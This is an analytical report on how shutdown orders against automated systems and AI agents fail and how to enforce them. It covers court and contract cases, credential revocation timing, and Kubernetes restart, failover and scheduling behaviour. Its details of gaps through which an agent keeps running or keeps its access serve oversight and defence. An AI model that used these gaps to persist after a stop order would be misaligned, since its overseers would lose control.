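The department announced the same day that it would seek an emergency rule. Arkansas law lets an agency skip the usual thirty days' notice if it finds an imminent peril to public health, safety or welfare, or if federal law requires the rule sooner. Such a rule needs legislators' approval and can last at most 120 days. On 17 May the department took a rule containing the same algorithm to a legislative subcommittee, which approved it. The next day the department filed the rule and sent the court a "notice of compliance". Kemp (2019),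 the state's chief justice, sets out this sequence in a dissent in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*.

The department argued that it had to act to prevent harm and avoid losing federal money. At a hearing on 23 May, the official who had signed the justification testified that she knew of no facts showing an imminent peril. She also said the department would not lose federal funding for people already in the programme. Griffen called the emergency "manufactured", suspended the rule after five days and held the department in contempt.

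With the algorithm suspended, the department had a backlog of 870 applications, and another 1,360 people were due for their yearly assessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department could have gone back to having nurses allocate the hours, but apparently had not tried. Its deputy director for the service testified that he knew of no explicit language preventing nurses from doing so, and of no request to the federal Medicaid agency to use a different assessment tool.

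While the appeals were pending, the department adopted a permanent rule through a different process, and the court lifted the injunction. In *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Supreme Court of Arkansas then dismissed the main appeal because there was nothing left to decide. A week later, on 18 April 2019, the justices overturned the contempt finding five to two, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

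The majority held that a party can be in contempt only of a command that is definite and express. Griffen had required a properly issued rule, and an emergency rule counts as one. Kemp objected that the question was whether the department should have issued an emergency rule at all. He has the better argument on the substance, since the rule brought back exactly what Griffen had just banned and the department could not show an emergency. But the majority's reading of the order's wording is hard to fault. Griffen could have closed this loophole by barring the algorithm until the department had given thirty days' notice, considered public comments and satisfied the court that it had done both.

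An order to the benefits agency could fail in the same way. If the order bars the agent "until the agency has an approved policy on automated decisions", the director can approve a one-page policy that evening and let the nightly job run.

### Equipment the supplier controls

ShotSpotter uses microphones, often mounted on poles, to detect gunfire and alert the police. Its maker, SoundThinking, owns the sensors and charges cities for the service. A city that ends its contract stops paying, but the sensors stay in place until the company removes them.

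San Diego's contract expired in September 2021, after the city council dropped a vote on extending it. South Side Weekly, in a joint investigation with WIRED, obtained emails showing that the company stayed in touch with the city's police for more than 15 months afterwards. In October 2021, at the department's request, it sent an officer a summary of a shooting with the location and number of rounds. In December 2022 a company director wrote that a few hundred sensors were still in place and "active even if the market isn't". Eight months later another director wrote that a colleague had been sending "test alerts" to police in San Diego and in San Antonio, where the contract had ended in 2017.

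The San Diego police maintain that the equipment has been off and unable to collect data since September 2021. The company would not discuss the emails, which it says former employees disclosed illegally. Even inside the company, not everyone knew about the police work. In October 2023, one person wrote that they had just learned the company still worked with police through old sensors.

The emails are good evidence that the sensors kept working, but weaker evidence that the police relied on them. A leaked map also showed about 30 active sensors in San Diego. Most were near a university campus, and the city police referred questions about them to the university's force, so these sensors may have belonged to a separate arrangement. The reporting does not describe any final switch-off.

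Police in New Bedford, Massachusetts, openly kept using SoundThinking's system after the city's contract ended on 30 June. The New Bedford Light found that officers were still answering alerts more than a month later. The president of the police union had assumed the system would be turned off, but then received seven notifications in 30 days. A police spokesperson said SoundThinking had kept the service running in the hope of a new agreement. The company warns investors in its 2025 annual report that it may serve a customer for months after a contract expires without knowing whether the customer will renew.

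Customers often cannot check for themselves whether a system is still running. New York's police told the City Comptroller's auditors that ShotSpotter does not tell them exactly where its sensors are. Officials in Detroit cannot verify the locations either, according to Governing's *Can Detroit Oversee Gunshot Sensors Without Knowing Where They Are?*. A city that does not know where the sensors are cannot inspect them. In Indianapolis, the sensors stayed up after a 2022 trial, and the company declined to tell Mirror Indy whether they were recording. The police there thought that removing them was the company's job.

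Flock's cameras photograph licence plates, which police forces can search through a shared network. Because the cameras are easy to see, three cities noticed that the company had put them back. Evanston, Illinois, switched off all 19 of its cameras on 26 August 2025, after a state audit found that Flock had let federal border officers search Illinois camera data. A month later, the city gave notice ending the contract.

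Flock took down 15 of the 18 fixed cameras by 8 September, then reinstalled all of them, apparently without asking the city, according to the Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist letter and wrapped the cameras in plastic sheeting, according to the Chicago Tribune's *After Evanston fires Flock, it reinstalls license-plate reader, so Evanston covers them*. Flock did not answer when the RoundTable asked why it had put them back. Nothing published shows that the reinstalled cameras took pictures, though the city plainly did not trust them to be off. Flock's public page for the Evanston Police Department, *Evanston IL PD Transparency Portal* (2025), still described the force as a user on 21 November, but this may only mean that nobody had taken the page down.

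Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated and removed 16 Flock cameras in late October 2025, according to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025). In December the police commissioner told a public meeting that Flock had since installed two more, which the city had discovered only that day. The city cancelled the contract. Flock attributed the installation to a "preexisting work order", Cambridge Day (2025) reported. In Grass Valley, California, cameras that the police had removed returned, allegedly because of an automated company system, according to TechRadar's *Flock’s controversial cameras were removed from this Californian city over privacy concerns*.

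If those explanations are true, the company's records still listed a camera for each spot, and somebody went out to replace the missing ones. An orchestrator replaces a stopped replica in much the same way. The benefits agency's contractor could repeat the mistake if a technician found the agent missing from a server, checked an old installation list and reinstalled it.

### Access borrowed from a partner

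Evanston continued to use Flock after switching off its own cameras. Until the contract ended on 26 September, its officers could still search plate data that other police forces had collected and shared. The City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025) announced this and promised that the city would neither collect nor share data. The city had planned this access as part of an orderly exit with an end date.

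The same arrangement without an end date would let an organisation formally comply with the order while still using the system. The benefits agency could shut down its own agent and ask a neighbouring authority, which uses the same product, to run its difficult claims as a favour. The agency's servers would show no activity and the contractor would bill it nothing, but tenants with hyphenated surnames would still be refused. An inspector would find the evidence in the neighbour's records. San Diego's officer did something similar by asking the supplier itself for the shooting summary after the contract had expired.

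To prevent this, the order has to cover using the system's output as well as running the system. It should also name the partners whose accounts or data the organisation can use.

### When continuing costs less than stopping

As sanctions, Griffen ordered the Arkansas department to publish monthly figures on its assessments and referred some of its lawyers to a professional-conduct committee. The Supreme Court's list of the sanctions did not include a fine. Having to report figures can embarrass an agency, but it does not provide money for nurses. With thousands of assessments to do, the department may have thought it cheaper to keep the algorithm and argue about the wording.

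A supplier can benefit from keeping a system running even if nobody pays for it. New Bedford had spent about $800,000 on ShotSpotter over five years. The sensors were already installed, so a couple of months of free alerts probably cost the company little and kept a renewal possible. If the contract had charged the company more than the service's daily price for each day it operated after expiry, the free alerts would have been a bad investment.

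In the Pentagon case, penalties worked on individuals. One official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Contractors also stood to lose defence work if they did not certify that they had removed Anthropic's products. But Franklin Turner, a government-contracts lawyer, said most vendors would struggle to certify this for their entire supply chain. They might not know, for example, whether their software contained open-source code from Anthropic. When people face a heavy penalty over something they cannot check, they tend to request exemptions, as Turner expected, or sign the certification based on a guess.

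The fines in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, may be too low to deter the largest developers. Fines also have to be collectable. If the benefits agent ran on servers belonging to a foreign company with no offices, staff or bank account in the country, a regulator could fine the company every day and receive nothing. The regulator would do better to order the agency, which it can reach, to stop sending claims and money abroad, and to order the income register to refuse the agent's requests.

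### Signs and safeguards

An inspector can check for most of these problems before asking anyone to explain them. The table lists a sign and a precaution for each. The signs are reasons to ask questions, but they don't prove misconduct.

| What keeps the system in use | Sign an inspector would see | Clause or step that would have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No replacement ready, as with Claude | One approved model, and no record of staff ever working without it | A second approved supplier, and a yearly exercise with the system switched off |
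| A loose phase-out, as with Claude | New workflows created after the order; use that stays level from month to month | A ban on new uses from the first day, monthly limits on use, and exemptions that expire |
| A new rule, as in Arkansas | The same test case produces the same result under the old rule and the new one | An order that names the formula and requires the court's approval before any return |
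| Sensors the supplier owns, as with ShotSpotter | Alerts on officers' phones dated after the contract ended | A list of locations, a switch-off date, and the customer's right to inspect and disconnect |
| Unfinished supplier work, as with Flock | Installation jobs for the customer still open in the supplier's records | Written proof that the supplier has cancelled every open job, before the first removal |
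| Borrowed access, as in Evanston | Searches by the organisation's staff in a partner's records | A ban on using results from anyone else's copy, with an end date for shared accounts |
| A penalty that is too small | Service that continues unpaid, or fines entered as a running cost | A daily charge higher than the value of a day's use |
| An operator abroad | Payments and data still going to the foreign company | An order to domestic customers and data suppliers to cut their connections |

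The yearly exercise would help the benefits agency most. If caseworkers process claims by hand for one day each spring, the director learns whether anyone still remembers the manual process, how many claims they can finish, and how much temporary help she would need. The exercise would delay some claims, so it should not fall in the week when rents are due.

### Defiance, legal challenge and orderly transition

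A system that is still running after the date of a shutdown order is not necessarily breaching it, because the order may allow time to comply. The order to stop using Claude allowed six months, so the Pentagon's use of it against Iran was within the limit, although headlines made it look like defiance. The staff who deliberately delayed complying were also within the limit, though anyone who used the time to add workflows was undermining its purpose. After the deadline, the department needed an exemption or a new order to keep using Claude. Without either, its use in the weeks the BBC's sources describe would be a breach, however good the reasons.

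An organisation that lawfully challenges an order leaves the decision to a court. Anthropic and the Arkansas department were both entitled to sue or appeal, and neither defied anyone by doing so. But filing an appeal does not normally suspend an order, so an organisation that wants to keep the system running in the meantime has to ask the court for permission.

Rulings can also leave an order in force for only some users. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, sided with Anthropic against the wider federal restrictions. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. MeriTalk concludes that the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude while the California ruling stands. Using Claude that autumn could therefore have been a breach in one department but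 not in another.

To judge whether an organisation is defying an order, it is useful to ask whether it had permission for each day of use and whether the person who kept the system on knew that it should be off. Secrecy is a poor guide. The Arkansas department announced its emergency rule in advance, won legislators' approval and told the court what it had done, but the trial judge found deliberate disobedience. The company's work with San Diego's police happened out of sight, but there was no shutdown order to defy.

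The second question is harder for Flock to answer. A forgotten work order could plausibly explain why a camera reappeared once, and even the cities that cancelled their contracts did not prove anything worse. But it is a weaker excuse for a company that has already made the same mistake in another city, and would be no excuse for a camera installed after a cease-and-desist letter.

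## Finding the system's agents and revoking their credentials

An operator that intends to obey a shutdown order still has to find everything the order covers. An agent's credentials stay valid after its program stops, so stopping the program is not enough. The operator has to list its agents, their owners, and what each agent can reach. It then has to disable each agent's identity, revoke its credentials, and check that every service now refuses them. It has to disable the identity before revoking the credentials, because otherwise the program may obtain a new credential a second later.

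### Listing the agents and their owners

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association that publishes security guidance, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). In the previous year, 82 percent had discovered agents they had not known about, and 41 percent had done so more than once. Only 21 percent had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19 percent were highly confident that they fully retire the agents they stop using.

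In the alliance's survey, 82 percent of respondents said they had found previously unknown agents during the year. The press release announced that 82 percent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an agent that someone has found is no longer unknown. In the same survey, 68 percent were highly confident that they could see what agents they had. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents were highly confident and had also found an agent they didn't know about.

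Just over half of the respondents said such agents turned up in internal scripts and automation, and 47 percent named language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins. Forty percent named purchased software with built-in automation, and the same share named workflows created by developers. The benefits agency's inventory therefore has to cover more than the claims agent the director knows about. A caseworker may have written a script that sends medical letters to a model for a summary, and the document-management software may have gained an agent in an update. Useful places to look include bills from model suppliers, the list of outside applications that staff have approved, scheduled jobs, and login records for accounts that don't belong to a person.

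Each agent on the list needs a named owner who can explain what it does and confirm that it has stopped. Baron (2026) reports on a smaller alliance survey from the same month, with 228 respondents. Twenty-eight percent said the security team decides how agents log in and what they can access, 21 percent named development or engineering, 19 percent IT and 9 percent the identity team. Another 9 percent said that nobody clearly owned these decisions. A third did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and 9 percent said it rarely or never did.

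Token Security paid for the larger survey and Aembit for the smaller. Both companies sell products for this problem, and each helped to write its survey's questionnaire, which may have encouraged alarming answers. Nobody inspected the respondents' systems. The 82 percent could also be too low, because people can only report agents that they have found. In the smaller survey, 63 percent agreed that teams in their organisation describe agents inconsistently, so one respondent may count as an agent what another calls a script. Some of those who were unsure about credentials may have been among the 18 percent whose organisations used no agents. The surveys are good enough to show that incomplete inventories are common, but a regulator could not use them to estimate the chance that a particular agency has missed something.

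### Listing what each agent can reach

For each agent, the administrator records the account it uses, the credentials it holds, when they expire, who can cancel them and who else relies on them. The claims agent's list would include credentials for the income register, the bank, the scanning company, the mail service and the cloud storage where the agency keeps its claims.

Shared accounts make it harder to find agents and revoke their credentials. In Baron's survey, which allowed several answers, 43 percent of respondents said their agents used shared or generic service accounts, and 31 percent let agents act under a human user's identity. Only 36 percent gave an agent its own identity. If the claims agent logs in to the income register as a caseworker, the register's records do not separate her lookups from the agent's, and disabling the account stops her work too. Baron writes that 68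 percent of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. This is slightly overstated, because the figure includes everyone who did not say they could tell them apart "very clearly".

Credentials also end up in many places. GitGuardian sells software for finding leaked credentials, and its annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), includes an analysis of 6,943 malware-infected machines. On average, each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and tool caches. Among GitGuardian's customers, about 28 percent of incidents began entirely outside code, for instance in Slack messages or in Jira, where staff track tasks. GitGuardian also found 24,008 credentials in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. An agent's builders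 are likely to leave such files behind.

Revoking the credential at the service makes every copy of it useless, so the administrator does not have to delete all eight copies before the deadline. Deleting the copies alone is much less effective, because she may have missed a ninth. The locations are still worth recording, because each may reveal another user of the credential. If the agent's register key also appears in the tax office's settings, the tax office will need a new key before she revokes the old one.

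### Disabling the identity

Disabling an account prevents it from obtaining new credentials, but providers differ in how they treat the ones it already has. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Google immediately rejects existing tokens for a disabled service account, which is an account used by software. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for software developers, can take up to an hour to react to a deleted account if it has to wait for the current token to expire.

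A disabled account is also easy to restore. A well-meaning technician who sees an error message can re-enable a Google service account with one click, and Google then accepts its existing tokens again. Deleting the account is more final, but Google Cloud recommends disabling it first, then waiting at least 24 hours and watching for unintended consequences. An administrator with a tight shutdown deadline can still follow this advice, because the agent loses its access when she disables the account, and she can delete it the next day.

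Some organisations shut down the server instead. In Baron's survey, 42 percent said they could limit an agent's access by terminating the computing environment in which it runs, while 49 percent said they could disable its identity and 49 percent said they could revoke its session tokens. Terminating the environment stops the copy inside it but doesn't disable a key saved on the contractor's laptop. Seven percent had no clear way to revoke an agent's access.

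### How services check credentials

How soon a revoked credential stops working depends mostly on whether the service looks it up on each request. A service that does will refuse the credential as soon as its records change, but one that relies on what is written in the credential will keep accepting it until the expiry date, unless somebody notifies the service of the revocation.

An API key is a long string of characters that a service checks against its records. Many keys have no expiry date and work until someone deletes them. Deletion can take time to take effect because a large provider has to update servers around the world. In ten trials over two days, the software-security company Aikido Security created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. Google's servers kept accepting the deleted keys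 for a median of about 16 minutes and at most 23, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. CyberInsider reported that a newer type of key for Google's Gemini models stopped working after about a minute, and service-account keys after about five seconds. Ten trials at one provider do not establish a general figure, but an administrator should not report that a key is disabled a minute after deleting it.

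OAuth is a standard that lets a program use a service without knowing the user's password. The program receives an access token, which it presents with each request. It often also receives a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. In Microsoft's login service, access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes and refresh tokens last 14 days or more, according to *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold* (Mohammad, 2024). If an administrator cancels only the access token, the agent is interrupted only until it uses its refresh token to get another.

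*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the internet standard for revoking these tokens. It requires login servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, the agent's last one works until it expires, even after the administrator has revoked the refresh token.

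Some access tokens are self-contained. The login server writes the account, permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it. The service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the login server, so it cannot tell whether the token has been cancelled. According to *Revoking Access*, a guide for developers who use OAuth, an operator can block renewals and wait for existing tokens to expire, or send its services a list of cancelled tokens to check. The operator could also replace the signing key, but that would cancel everyone else's tokens along with the agent's.

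Temporary cloud sessions give a program access to a cloud company's servers and storage for a limited time. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a program can take on a role, which is a set of permissions that several users may share. The session lasts an hour by default and up to 12 hours if the administrator allows it. To end a session early, an administrator can add a rule that denies everything to any session that began before a certain moment. The session's credentials remain valid, but the rule blocks them because AWS checks their permissions at every use. AWS's documentation is confusing because it uses "revoke" both for invalidating credentials and for denying their permissions. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* tells customers that nobody can revoke these credentials once AWS has issued them, while *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* gives instructions for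 revoking them.

That rule applies to everyone who uses the role. It does not affect sessions that begin more than about 30 seconds after the administrator adds it, so she also has to stop the agent from opening new sessions. The rule does not affect long-term keys either. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* adds that permission changes may take a few minutes to take effect, and that some resources, such as a storage area, have their own access rules. If those rules separately grant the agent access, the administrator has to deny it access there too.

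A program often logs in to a service account with a key file and receives short-lived tokens in return. Google Cloud warns that deleting the key does not revoke tokens the program has already obtained. The administrator has to disable the account to cut off those tokens.

An agent can also identify itself with a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. The agent's program uses the matching private key, which it keeps secret, to prove that the certificate is its own. The service checks the expiry date and the signature of the authority that issued the certificate. The authority can revoke a certificate early, but a service that doesn't check the authority's revocation records will keep accepting it until it expires.

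Owners do not always ask for revocation when they should. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public records of website certificates and found about 2,600 matching certificates that were still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian emailed some 600 organisations, and fewer than 10 percent replied. The certificates were revoked only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them. These certificates belonged to websites, but if an AI agent's operator did not respond, a regulator could likewise ask the issuing authority to revoke the agent's certificate.

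Some permissions are tied to a staff member's account. Suppose a caseworker clicked "Allow" so that an outside assistant could read her mailbox. The mail provider stores that grant under her account, and the assistant's maker holds the tokens. Even if the agency disabled every account it had created for an agent, the assistant could still read her mail until she or an administrator withdrew the grant at the mail provider. The retired meeting tool in the tianpan.co example kept its access to Google Workspace through a leftover grant like this one.

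### Checking that each service refuses

A success message is weak evidence that the right token has been revoked. Under Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard, a login server sends the same success code, 200, whether it has revoked a token or received one that was already invalid. An administrator who pastes in an old token by mistake gets the same response as one who revokes the right token. If the server sends 503, meaning it is unavailable, the administrator has to assume that the token still exists and try again.

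The better test is to make a harmless request to each service with the revoked credential, such as asking for the date of the last update, and see whether the service refuses it. She also has to try to get a new credential from the disabled account, which should fail too. One refusal is not enough because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues point out, a revocation may reach some servers before others, so the next request could go to a server that still accepts the credential. For this reason, Aikido kept sending requests for several minutes after the last success, and the agency can do the same but send them less often.

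She also has to check whether a request failed because the service rejected the credential or because the service was down. If the income register is offline for maintenance, the credential may work again when the register returns. She should record the time and the exact response for each service. These tests cover only the credentials she has, so the agency will also need to monitor the services' own records after the stop.

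### An order that arrives at 17:00

Suppose the benefits agency receives a shutdown order at 17:00 on Monday. The claims agent holds four credentials:

- An access token for the case files, valid for one hour from 16:40.
- A cloud session that lets it use the agency's servers and storage, valid for 12 hours from 15:00.
- A self-contained signed token for the income register, valid for 24 hours from noon.
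- An API key for the same register, with no expiry date. The contractor received it while building the agent and still has it in the test installation. It is not in the agency's inventory.

The table compares two responses. In both, the administrator blocks the agent from obtaining new credentials at 17:00. In the first, she lets the existing ones run out, while in the second she also revokes everything on her list. The case-file service looks up its tokens, so it refuses the first one immediately. She denies the cloud session at 17:10, which takes effect five minutes later. The register's duty officer has to add the signed token to a list of cancelled tokens, and does so at 18:30.

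| Credential | Stops working if she only blocks new ones | Stops working if she revokes each listed one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-hour access token | Monday 17:40 | Monday 17:05 |
| Twelve-hour cloud session | Tuesday 03:00 | Monday 17:15 |
| Signed token valid for a day | Tuesday 12:00 | Monday 18:30 |
| Contractor's unlisted key | When someone finds and deletes it | When someone finds and deletes it |

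With the first response, the agent can still look up claimants' incomes for an hour unless somebody has cancelled its scheduled job. The job starts at two in the morning, when the cloud session and the signed token are both valid, and the session expires at three.

The second response closes the listed credentials within 90 minutes of the order. If the administrator reported at 18:30 that the agent had no access left, she would be wrong, because one key would still work. Suppose the contractor finds its key on Thursday morning and the register deletes it at 10:00. If the deletion takes as long as the slowest one in Aikido's trials, the key stops working at 10:23, almost 64 hours after her report.

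A short formula gives the real end of access. For each credential *i*, let *e* be its expiry time, *r* the time when someone revokes it, and *d* the delay before the service acts on the revocation. The agent's access ends at

max over all *i* of min(*eᵢ*, *rᵢ* + *dᵢ*)

Each credential stops working when it expires or when its revocation takes effect, whichever comes first, and the agent loses access when the last one stops. For the contractor's key, *e* is infinite because the key never expires, and *r* is unknown until Thursday. Cutting the lifetime of the case-file token from an hour to five minutes would be wasted effort, because the agent's access would still end at 10:23 on Thursday.

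### How long a forgotten key can last

Forgotten credentials can keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had found in 2022 that people had accidentally published on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. All of them had worked when GitGuardian first found them, and more than 64 percent still did. A year earlier the figure had been nearly 70 percent, so only about one in twelve of the credentials that still worked then stopped working during 2025.

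| Year of the leak | Still valid in the latest test |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 64 percent |
| 2023 | 66 percent |
| 2024 | 70 percent |
| 2025 | 77 percent |

Owners had dealt with almost a quarter of the credentials from 2025, and the figures for older years are not much lower. Each year contains different keys, so the table does not follow one group over time, but it suggests that people who revoke a leaked key usually do so within the first year, and that a key still valid after that will probably stay valid for years.

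GitGuardian attributes this mainly to fear of breaking something. Keys end up in build systems, software packages and suppliers' settings, and a team that does not know what depends on a key tends to "do nothing". The company sells tools for managing such keys, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the retest result comes from measurement rather than a survey.

GitGuardian's measurement is only a rough guide to what would happen with the contractor's key. Everyone in its sample had published a credential where strangers could find it, and GitGuardian emails people when it detects this, so they had more reason to act than a contractor with a private key. But some of the keys in public code must belong to abandoned hobby projects whose owners don't care, while a contractor may at least answer a letter from the agency. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10 percent of valid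 credentials have little impact, for example because they only open a test environment.

### Remedies and their costs

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a poor inventory, because they expire whether or not anyone remembers them. But a program that renews its token every five minutes needs the login server to be available each time. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". If the claims agent were still in lawful use, a ten-minute login server outage could interrupt a night's payments.

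With shared revocation signals, the login server notifies each service directly when an account loses access. Microsoft calls its version continuous access evaluation and bases it on an open standard, the OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. Participating services are meant to respond almost immediately, though a signal can take up to 15 minutes to reach them. Changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day to take effect, so in an emergency an administrator has to revoke the user's sessions explicitly.

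Because tokens in these sessions can be revoked faster, Microsoft lets them last up to 28 hours instead of one. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) accepts this reasoning if all the applications involved support the signals. But if a signal fails to arrive, an agent could keep its access for more than a day instead of losing it within an hour.

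The signals are also more limited for agents than for people. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says that, for software accounts, the signals apply only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft's cloud services. They do not cover managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft manages for the customer. Developers also have to switch the feature on. An income register that the government runs on its own servers would receive no signal.

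Giving each agent its own identity makes revocation more precise. AWS lets an administrator deny one named session while other users of the same role continue working, but only if the program gave the session a distinctive name when opening it. An operator has to arrange this before the shutdown order arrives, which takes a moderate amount of work. In Baron's survey, 23 percent estimated that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's login takes one to three days of engineering time, 20 percent said four to ten days, and 7 percent said longer. That time would add up for an organisation with two hundred agents, so a busy team might reuse an existing account instead.

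An open standard called SPIFFE can reduce the work. It gives each running program an identity that other services can verify. The program uses this identity to get short-lived access to those services, so developers do not have to copy a permanent key into its settings. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE for AI agents as well as ordinary software. The agency still has to decide whether each program should be running and remove its permissions if it should not.

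Revoking too much access can also do harm. AWS warns that ending all of a role's sessions can make users lose unsaved work. The harm could be worse at the benefits agency. If the claims agent, the payment system and the translation helper shared one role, an administrator who ended all its sessions at 17:00 would also stop rent payments to tenants whose claims a caseworker had approved by hand, and the tax office would lose its translations. She could restore the other users quickly if she knew who they were, so the inventory has to record them. The yearly exercise with the agent switched off is a good time to check that the inventory is complete, because the agency can revoke the agent's access on a quiet day and see who else is affected.

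Expiry by default would have helped most with the contractor's key. Revocation signals and separate identities work on accounts the operator knows about, whereas an expiry date also ends access that everyone has forgotten. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes supplier access that ends automatically after an approved period, or sooner if the customer revokes it. The income register could let outside keys expire after 30 days unless their holders ask for renewal. These requests would also give the register's staff a current list of key holders. Some holders will forget to renew, so the register might allow a longer period for systems that pay people's rent than for a contractor's test installation.

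## Copies, automatic restarts and systems nobody can recall

When an administrator revokes every credential on her list, she cuts the agent off from the services she knows about, but its program keeps running. Any running copy that holds a key missing from her list can still use it, so she also has to stop the copies and keep them from restarting. This is difficult because engineers build online services to survive the sudden loss of a program, a server or a whole building. The software that restores a service after a fault will also restore it after a shutdown order, unless somebody changes its settings.

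### How an orchestrator replaces what stops

*ReplicaSet*, a page in the documentation for the widely used orchestrator Kubernetes, describes a simple loop. The administrator sets a target number of replicas and supplies a template for making them. Kubernetes counts the replicas that carry a certain label, then creates or deletes replicas until the count matches the target. It replaces any that are "deleted or terminated for any reason".

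Killing a replica reduces the number running but doesn't change the target number, so the control loop starts a replacement. To stop the replicas for good, the administrator has to set the target to zero or delete the whole group.

The usual command for deleting the group removes the controller, which counts the replicas, and all the replicas with it. With one option, however, the command removes only the controller, and the replicas keep answering claims. Nothing will replace them if they crash, but if someone later creates a controller that looks for the same label, it will take over managing them.

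A replica can also keep running without being counted. Engineers who want to examine a faulty replica sometimes change its label, which removes it from the group, and the orchestrator starts a replacement. If the benefits agent has twelve replicas and an engineer relabels one, thirteen copies are running but the group's count is still twelve. Setting the target to zero removes those twelve and leaves the relabeled one running.

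### Twelve replicas in three regions

Suppose the agent's twelve replicas run in three regions, four in each, and every region has its own orchestrator with a target of four replicas. Two other parts of the system normally have no copies running. One reads scanned letters and starts when a letter arrives, and the other runs the nightly reassessment. The administrator receives the shutdown order at 17:00 on Monday.

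| Time | What happens | Copies running a few minutes later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 17:00 | She kills all twelve replicas | 12 |
| Monday 17:10 | She sets the target to zero in the northern region | 8 |
| Monday 17:20 | She sets the other two targets to zero | 0 |
| Tuesday 02:00 | The nightly job starts its own copy, which finishes by five | 1 |
| Tuesday 08:15 | A scanned letter enters the queue | 1 |

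The first step only causes a short delay for claimants. The second stops the system in the north, but the agency's website then sends northern claims to the eight remaining replicas, giving each 50% more work. If the agency uses an autoscaler, which raises the target number of replicas when they are busy, the other two regions might soon be running twelve between them.

By 17:30 the administrator can check all three regions and correctly see no replicas. The letter reader is also at zero, as it is on any quiet evening, so she sees nothing unusual. KEDA's *Scaling Deployments, StatefulSets & Custom Resources* describes a Kubernetes add-on that works this way, shutting a service down when its queue is empty and starting it again when a message arrives. The add-on's pause setting holds a service at zero whatever the queue contains, and she needs to use it. She also has to send the waiting letters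 to a caseworker, or the agent will work through them as soon as somebody lifts the pause.

The nightly job has its own schedule. According to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, suspending a schedule prevents later runs but does not affect a job that has already started. If she suspends it at five past two, that night's thousand reassessments go ahead. Runs that fall due during the suspension count as missed, and if nobody has set a deadline for late starts, the orchestrator makes up for them as soon as the suspension is lifted. An engineer who lifts it at eleven one morning, just to check a setting, could start a reassessment within seconds. After more than a hundred missed runs, the orchestrator logs an error and does not catch up, but a nightly job takes over three months to miss that many. It is safer to save a copy of the schedule for the investigators and then delete the original.

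Her zeros may not last either. Many organisations keep their intended settings in Git, a system that stores files and records every change to them, and use a deployment tool to apply those settings to the servers. Red Hat Scholars' *Argo CD Self-Healing Capabilities*, a tutorial for one such tool, explains that when "self-heal" is on, the tool restores any live setting that differs from Git, including the number of replicas. The tutorial presents this as protection against someone accidentally running a command on the wrong service, but it would also change an administrator's zeros back to fours during an ordered shutdown. Self-heal is off by default, according to Argo CD's documentation, so she has to check whether the agency has turned it on. If it is on, she must change the number of replicas in Git.

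The order of the steps therefore matters. Perez compares stopping an agent with shutting down a chemical plant, where operators follow a written sequence because closing the wrong valve first can cause the accident they are trying to prevent. He argues that a clean stop also requires closing, one after another, the tasks and instructions the agent leaves behind. For the benefits agent, a sensible sequence is to change the targets in Git, pause the letter reader, delete the schedule, set the live targets to zero, and then search the servers for anything still running, including replicas outside any group.

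Some replicas will take a while to stop. KEDA's documentation gives the example of a replica that is 2.9 hours into a three-hour task when the orchestrator signals it to shut down. The developers can give it a grace period to finish, during which its status reads "Terminating". A long grace period is useful in an ordinary update, but after a shutdown order it lets the agent keep deciding claims. The agency should decide in advance how much unfinished work it is willing to lose.

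### Failover, offline devices and backups

Failover moves work from failed equipment to working equipment. It can defeat an official's attempt to stop an agent by cutting connections, because replicas of the agent may keep running on the other side of the severed connections.

AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* explains what happens when machines lose contact with their orchestrator. Suppose the northern region has three zones, which are separate groups of machines, and two of its four replicas are in the zone that loses contact. The orchestrator waits 40 seconds before it treats the machines as unhealthy and another five minutes before it starts two replacements in the other zones. The two original replicas are still running, because no instruction to stop can reach them, so the region now has six copies of the agent instead of four. The orchestrator lists the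 two originals as "Terminating" until the connection returns, even if that takes a week.

If the orchestrator loses contact with every machine, it starts no replacements and the old copies all keep running. AWS saw these results with default settings and a particular test application, and warns that other set-ups may behave differently. According to the same page, a machine that restarts while it is cut off does not bring its copies back, because it first has to get its instructions from the orchestrator. This helps the administrator, because if the target is zero by the time the machine reconnects, it runs nothing.

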